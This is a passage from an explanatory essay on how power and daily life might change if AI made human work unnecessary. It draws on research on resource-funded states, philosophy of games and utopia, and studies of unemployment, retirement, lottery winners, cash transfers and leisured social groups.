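Norway turned out differently. It found oil in 1969, taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts the government's oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under a spending guideline, the government draws about 3 percent of it a year to help pay for public services. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil. The government also still relies on its people, since most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay taxes on their wages.

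Alaska's voters created a similar fund in 1976, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. When oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because legislators have to approve the money each year. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising larger dividends, but the state has still mostly paid less than the old formula would have given. The dividend has survived for more than forty years, but voters who wanted a larger one couldn't stop politicians from cutting it when money was short.

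The rulers of the Gulf monarchies treat citizens generously although they don't depend on taxing them. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, and citizens have little say in who governs. So a government can meet people's needs without relying on their work or votes. But citizens are only about a tenth of Qatar's population. The foreigners who do most of the work get far less, and the ruler decides who counts as a citizen.

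Examples from a few countries can't settle the matter, so researchers have compared many. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that these countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed countries over long periods and found that becoming more dependent on oil generally didn't make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept much more of the money. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that natural resources slowed economic growth in countries with weak institutions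 but not in those with strong ones.

This research supports a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. Oil money seems to help dictators stay in power, but there is little evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. A democracy that secured its citizens' claims to AI income early might therefore do as well as Norway. However, rulers funded by oil still need human soldiers and police, so AI may be more dangerous than the evidence from oil suggests.

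Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if people's work became useless. People have power if their work is needed, but also if they can do enough damage. They compare the change to the decline of physical labor, after which people had to go to the gym to stay fit. Societies would likewise need a deliberate way to keep power widely shared. But Trammell and Patel don't describe one in detail, and their example of someone who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him isn't a safe basis for a society. Drago and Laine would rather spread AI tools widely, so that ordinary people remain economically useful for as long as possible, and strengthen democratic institutions in the meantime.

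The owners might also provide for everyone because it would cost them little. If their capital earned 10 percent a year, a family that gave away 5 percent of its income and reinvested the rest would, after fifty years, still have about four-fifths as much as an equally rich family that gave nothing. Competition between owners would therefore not quickly eliminate the generous ones. But if people had no vote or useful work, they could do little to stop a generous owner's heirs from keeping the money.

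## How people live when they do not need to work

If a government or a group of generous owners kept paying for everyone's food, housing and medical care, people would not need to work. They would still have to fill the hours that jobs now take up, in a society where machines could do almost anything useful better than they could. Philosophers have asked what would be left worth doing. Economists and psychologists have studied people who already live without jobs or with money they didn't earn, though these people all live in societies that still depend on human work.

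### Would people just play games?

Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) retells Aesop's fable in defense of the grasshopper, who played all summer while the ant worked. The book ends with a utopia in which people control supercomputers by thought and get whatever they want immediately, as Yorke (2018) explains in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*. Suits argues that games would be the only thing left for these people to do, and that playing them is therefore the highest good.

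Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, but the rules forbid her to carry it there, and she accepts them because they make golf possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, since he would gladly get rid of the obstacle. In Suits's utopia, though, anyone who harvests by hand, builds a house or does scientific research is playing.

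Thomas Hurka, who wrote the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, thinks difficult activities are good in themselves, and he offers a rough way to measure their value. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth seven units. If four of them are instead means to two others, and all six are means to the last, the seven are worth 17. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone needed the result, so a carpenter could achieve as much in utopia as she does now.

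But Hurka doesn't accept that games are the highest good. Hurka (2019) lists pleasure, understanding and love among the other things that make a life good. If he is right, people in Suits's utopia would have more to live for than Suits thought, because they could still love one another without turning love into a game.

Suits describes how his utopia might fail in a passage Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. Its inhabitants decide that lives made up of games are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses built by humans are more valuable than houses built by computers. Eventually they ban the computers, and everyone comes to believe that carpentry is vital work again.

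This story is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that a preference for human work, or laws that require it, will keep people busy. Calling that preference a delusion would be unfair to a dying person who wants a companion who can feel. The story applies better to a country that bans machines from filling in forms so that clerks can feel useful.

Yorke has also argued that we can't really imagine the games these people would play. Suits's utopia rules out harm and boredom, which seems to exclude boxing, because it injures people, and chess, because players with endless time might exhaust it. John Danaher, who wrote about rule by algorithm, answers on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that doctors in utopia could repair a boxer's injuries. He adds that people could enjoy a game until they mastered it and then take up another, and that a machine's solution to a game needn't be one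 a human could use. People have kept playing chess since Deep Blue beat the world champion, which supports that last point.

### Virtual worlds and artificial purpose

In his own book, *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher fears that automation will turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive benefits and no longer change anything themselves. Games might not remove this danger. People could respond by merging with machines to keep up, which he calls the cyborg ideal, or by withdrawing into virtual worlds. He prefers the virtual worlds, partly because cyborgs would go on working and competing under the same unjust conditions as today, according to Vector's review of the book. He also argues that much of what we call reality is already virtual.

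Danaher suggests on his blog that people whose material needs are met may come to pursue status as urgently as their ancestors pursued food, which would make the games they play as stressful as jobs. Another problem is that a player could lead an army in a virtual world while having no say over the AI that supplies its electricity. She would have plenty to do, but outside the game she would still be a moral patient, someone affected by others' decisions, including any decision to switch the game off.

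In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort has no practical use. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two problems. In "shallow redundancy", machines do everyone's job. In "deep redundancy", even the things people do for themselves become pointless, because tiny robots can exercise their bodies while they sleep and brain editing can teach them French without study.

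For shallow redundancy, Bostrom recommends a culture that prepares people for leisure, with an education in things like art, sport, nature and conversation. For deep redundancy, he suggests intense pleasure, the appreciation of beauty, and "artificial purpose", meaning challenges designed to make people use their abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one of his more elaborate ideas, in which one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would matter to somebody. Bostrom also mentions rituals, such as church services, because a robot cannot take part on a person's behalf.

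Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out whether all this would make up for what people lost. According to a leading theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life requires producing something of value, which nobody in deep utopia could do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, but he doesn't defend this systematically against other theories. Astral Codex Ten criticizes the Everest pledge as gimmicky, and it is hard to see why the climber would feel needed once she knew her friend had arranged to be sad for her benefit.

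Deep redundancy would require technology far beyond an AI that can do every job. Shallow redundancy is much closer to an AI-run society where people's needs are met, and we can learn something about it from people alive today.

### Unemployed and retired people

In 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the best-known study of unemployment, about Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory had closed by 1930. About three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. The researchers watched from a window and timed people walking down the main street. Men walked slowly and kept stopping, while women, who still had households to run, stopped less often.

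The villagers had also lost most of their income. The researchers sorted families by how well they were coping, and those who coped best had nearly twice as much money per person as the most apathetic. We therefore can't tell from Marienthal how much of the apathy came from having nothing to do and how much from hunger and worry.

Later research has confirmed that unemployed people feel worse. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009) and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, compared with 16 percent of those with jobs. Part of the gap could be because people with depression are more likely to lose their jobs. But studies that followed the same people over time found that their mental health got worse after they lost work and better after they found it.

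From 2020, a program in the same Austrian town offered a job to everyone who had been unemployed for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned people to start early or late and found that the jobs improved participants' well-being as well as their finances. Those assigned to start later also felt better and more included before they had earned anything, although they knew that a wage was coming.

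In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work from those of money by randomly dividing 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group got a simple job, one got the same amount of money without working, and one served as a comparison. The job improved people's well-being much more than the money did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for free. But people in a refugee camp have very little else to do, so the experiment may have compared work with boredom more than with good leisure.

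Retired people are better off than most unemployed people, and no one expects them to look for work. Many people retire because they are ill, so comparing retirees with workers would make retirement look worse than it is. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov avoided this problem in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (2018) by using the ages at which Americans qualify for pensions, since people's health doesn't suddenly change at those ages. They found that retirement made people healthier and more satisfied with life.

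Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that American men's death rate rises by about 2 percent at 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working. Retirement may be good for most people but harm a minority who lose their routine or their friends.

Retirees have also usually worked for decades, and they and their neighbors tend to think they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old who had never had a job could not think of her free time as earned. Retirement shows that people can enjoy many years without a job, but not that they could do without one from the start.

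### Lottery winners and cash recipients

A lottery gives money to people at random, so economists can compare winners with other players who held the same number of tickets. David Cesarini and colleagues did this with Swedish records in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). Winners' yearly earnings from work fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize, or about $1,100 for a $100,000 prize. If that pattern held for much larger prizes, a person earning $40,000 a year would have to win about $3.6 million before giving up work.

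Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini later surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after their wins. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), they report that people who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, even more than a decade later. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. So there is little truth in the popular idea that a windfall ruins people. But most winners kept their jobs, and those who quit still had friends who worked, so we can learn rather little from the Swedish studies about a life without work.

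The research group OpenResearch ran the largest recent US trial of giving people a regular income, from 2020 to 2023. It randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. According to Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), people who got the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week than the others, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and they didn't end up in better jobs.

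The money reduced recipients' stress and psychological distress in the first year, but these benefits had disappeared by the second. The payments may have stopped feeling special, or people may have started to worry about them ending. In any case, $12,000 a year was below the poverty line for someone living alone, and a person who quit her job to live on it would have had to explain a three-year gap to her next employer.

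Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, which reported its results in 2025, gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, and reported better mental health and greater satisfaction with life. All of them were between 21 and 40 and lived alone, so the study did not cover parents living with small children, who have the most obvious use for extra time at home.

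Two other programs address the problem of payments that end. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found no drop in the total amount people worked, though many had moved from wage labor to their own businesses. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that Alaska's yearly dividend, which has no end date, left employment unchanged but increased part-time work. Neither payment is large enough to live on, so these programs can't show what people would do if they never had to earn anything.

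### Aristocrats, society ladies and West Enders

Some groups have lived for generations without needing jobs, or without caring much about the jobs they had. In her 2026 essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier uses these groups to test the hopeful idea that people freed from work would live for their relationships. She thinks they would, but she doesn't welcome the prospect.

Her first example is the court of Louis XIV at Versailles. The duc de Saint-Simon, who wrote the most famous memoirs of it, spent much of his life arguing over matters like whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theater to see who else was there. They lived in comfort, but they could get land or a position only through connections, so each conversation was a chance to gain or lose favor.

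Collier thinks a better modern comparison is with the upper-class women in a Midwestern city whom Susan Ostrander studied in a 1984 work. These women had grown up without expecting to work, and only one of them had a job. They spent much of their time on the boards of operas and hospitals, raising money. About a third disliked this work but felt they had to do it. Few seemed to mind whether it achieved much, and one said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Many also wanted to stop the organizations' paid staff and clients from gaining too much influence.

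The third group, Italian Americans in Boston's West End, did work. Herbert Gans lived among them in 1957 and 1958 and found that they saw their jobs as little more than a way to pay for evenings with relatives and childhood friends. The community was warm but strict, and other boys might bully a boy for doing well at school. When the city decided to demolish the neighborhood, the residents repeatedly failed to organize against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

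Collier's explanation is that people everywhere want respect. If they get it by belonging to a group, they have to guard the group's reputation and watch who joins. A job lets people earn respect from strangers for what they can do, and pays them enough that they don't have to flatter anyone to survive. Collier credits Adam Smith and other Scottish thinkers with the idea that this made real friendship easier, because people no longer chose their friends for protection.

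Collier picked these three groups, and each had other reasons to behave as it did. The courtiers were competing for favors from one king. Ostrander's women depended on husbands with jobs or family money, and Collier suspects that the working society around them made them nicer than courtiers. The West Enders were poor and had good reason to distrust officials, and those who wanted a different life had already moved away.

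The effect of dependence seems most likely to carry over to an AI-run society. If a few owners of machines handed out incomes as gifts, people would have the same reason to flatter them that courtiers had to flatter the king. If everyone received an income by right, they wouldn't need a patron to eat. They would still want respect, and some would probably seek it by excluding others, but people who lost their friends would not also lose their homes.

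### Idle alone or idle together

Nearly everyone in these studies was out of work while other people had jobs. Unemployed people may feel worthless because they have no work, or because they compare themselves with people who have jobs. If nobody's work were needed, the second reason would disappear.

There is good evidence that comparison with others affects how people feel about being out of work. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark followed people in Britain and found that losing a job hurt men less if unemployment was high in their region or if their partner was also out of work. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after and little had changed except what they were called and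 what other people expected of them.

But comparison can't explain everything. Most of Marienthal's families were out of work together and were still miserable, though they were also poor and hoped the factory would reopen. Most of the refugees in Bangladesh also had neighbors without jobs, and they still valued the work more than the money. Collier describes a similar reaction among Americans during the pandemic. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss found that many people who had enjoyed the extra free time were very relieved to return to work, because they missed their colleagues and feeling competent. But lockdowns had closed most of the places where they might have found those things outside work.

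Most of the shame of unemployment would probably fade if everyone lost their jobs, but people would likely still need some regular activity that others valued. In her later work, Jahoda similarly argued that besides a wage, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a place in society and a reason to be active. None of these has to come from an employer, but Marienthal shows that people with free time don't automatically arrange them for themselves.

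The hardest period might come before full automation. If machines had taken half of all jobs, people without jobs would have as much free time as people in an AI-run society, but they would still feel the shame of being unemployed in an ordinary recession. Unlike their grandchildren, they would also have grown up expecting to work.

Sharing the remaining jobs could soften the loss of work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues, in *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), used surveys of more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that one day of paid work a week was associated with most of the mental health benefit of a full-time job. The people who took such jobs may have been recovering already, so the true effect could be smaller. If 19 million American jobs were protected because the public found automating them repugnant, splitting each 40-hour job into five 8-hour ones would employ 95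 million people, well over half of today's workforce.

### Roles people could keep by choice

People could also meet these needs without paid jobs, through things they already do for other reasons, most obviously parenting. It fills the day, and the women of Marienthal seem to have coped better with their days because their families still needed them, although many also said they missed the factory. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom worries that even parenting would lose its point if an AI nanny could raise the child better. This treats a parent as a supplier of childcare, but a four-year-old who wants her father to read to her at bedtime wants him partly because he is her father, even if someone else reads better. Many people have no children, though, and parents are needed in this way for perhaps fifteen or twenty years.

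Sport already gives millions of people a routine, teammates and something to get better at, and hardly any of them are paid. Astral Codex Ten doubts that it would survive in deep utopia, because if scientists knew exactly how much each person could lift after a given training program, a weightlifting contest would only show who had missed a session. That problem is distant, and it would affect professionals more than amateurs, since most people who play soccer on Sundays already know that they will never be very good.

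Worship is harder to automate than either, because a prayer said by a machine doesn't count as yours. It also provides most of what Jahoda listed, including a weekly schedule and a community that notices when someone is missing. But it only does this for people who believe or at least like the company, so a government can't prescribe it to the unemployed as a source of structure.

Teaching would change more. If a machine taught algebra better than a person, parents would have to decide whether a human teacher was worth the slower progress. Adults could still coach a team, lead a choir or show a teenager how to fix a bicycle, because much of the value of these activities comes from doing them together. These roles would also bring them respect from people outside their families, which Collier thinks we would miss most about jobs.

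There might not be enough of the more prominent roles. In a town of 10,000 adults, a council of 15, 100 coaches, and 50 choir leaders and clergy would make up less than 2 percent of the adults. Everyone else could take part, but most would not be essential in the way a choir leader is to a rehearsal. The town could open these positions to more people by having many small choirs instead of one good one and by rotating who leads them. Otherwise, one set of families might keep the best positions for themselves, as happened on the boards in Ostrander's study.

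Local politics differs from the other roles because the work might still have real consequences. Residents who argue over whether to build on a field are settling something that matters to them, whereas a golfer's obstacles are unnecessary, and an AI can't tell the residents what they ought to want. Astral Codex Ten notes that Bostrom hardly discusses politics, although even a deep utopia would have disputes to settle, such as whether to allow places where climbers can fall to their deaths. Local politics would give people a purpose only if the council could reject its AI advisers' proposals and its members understood them well enough to do so. The West Enders had close friendships and spent most evenings together, but they had no unions or clubs in which to practice that kind of work, and they lost their neighborhood.
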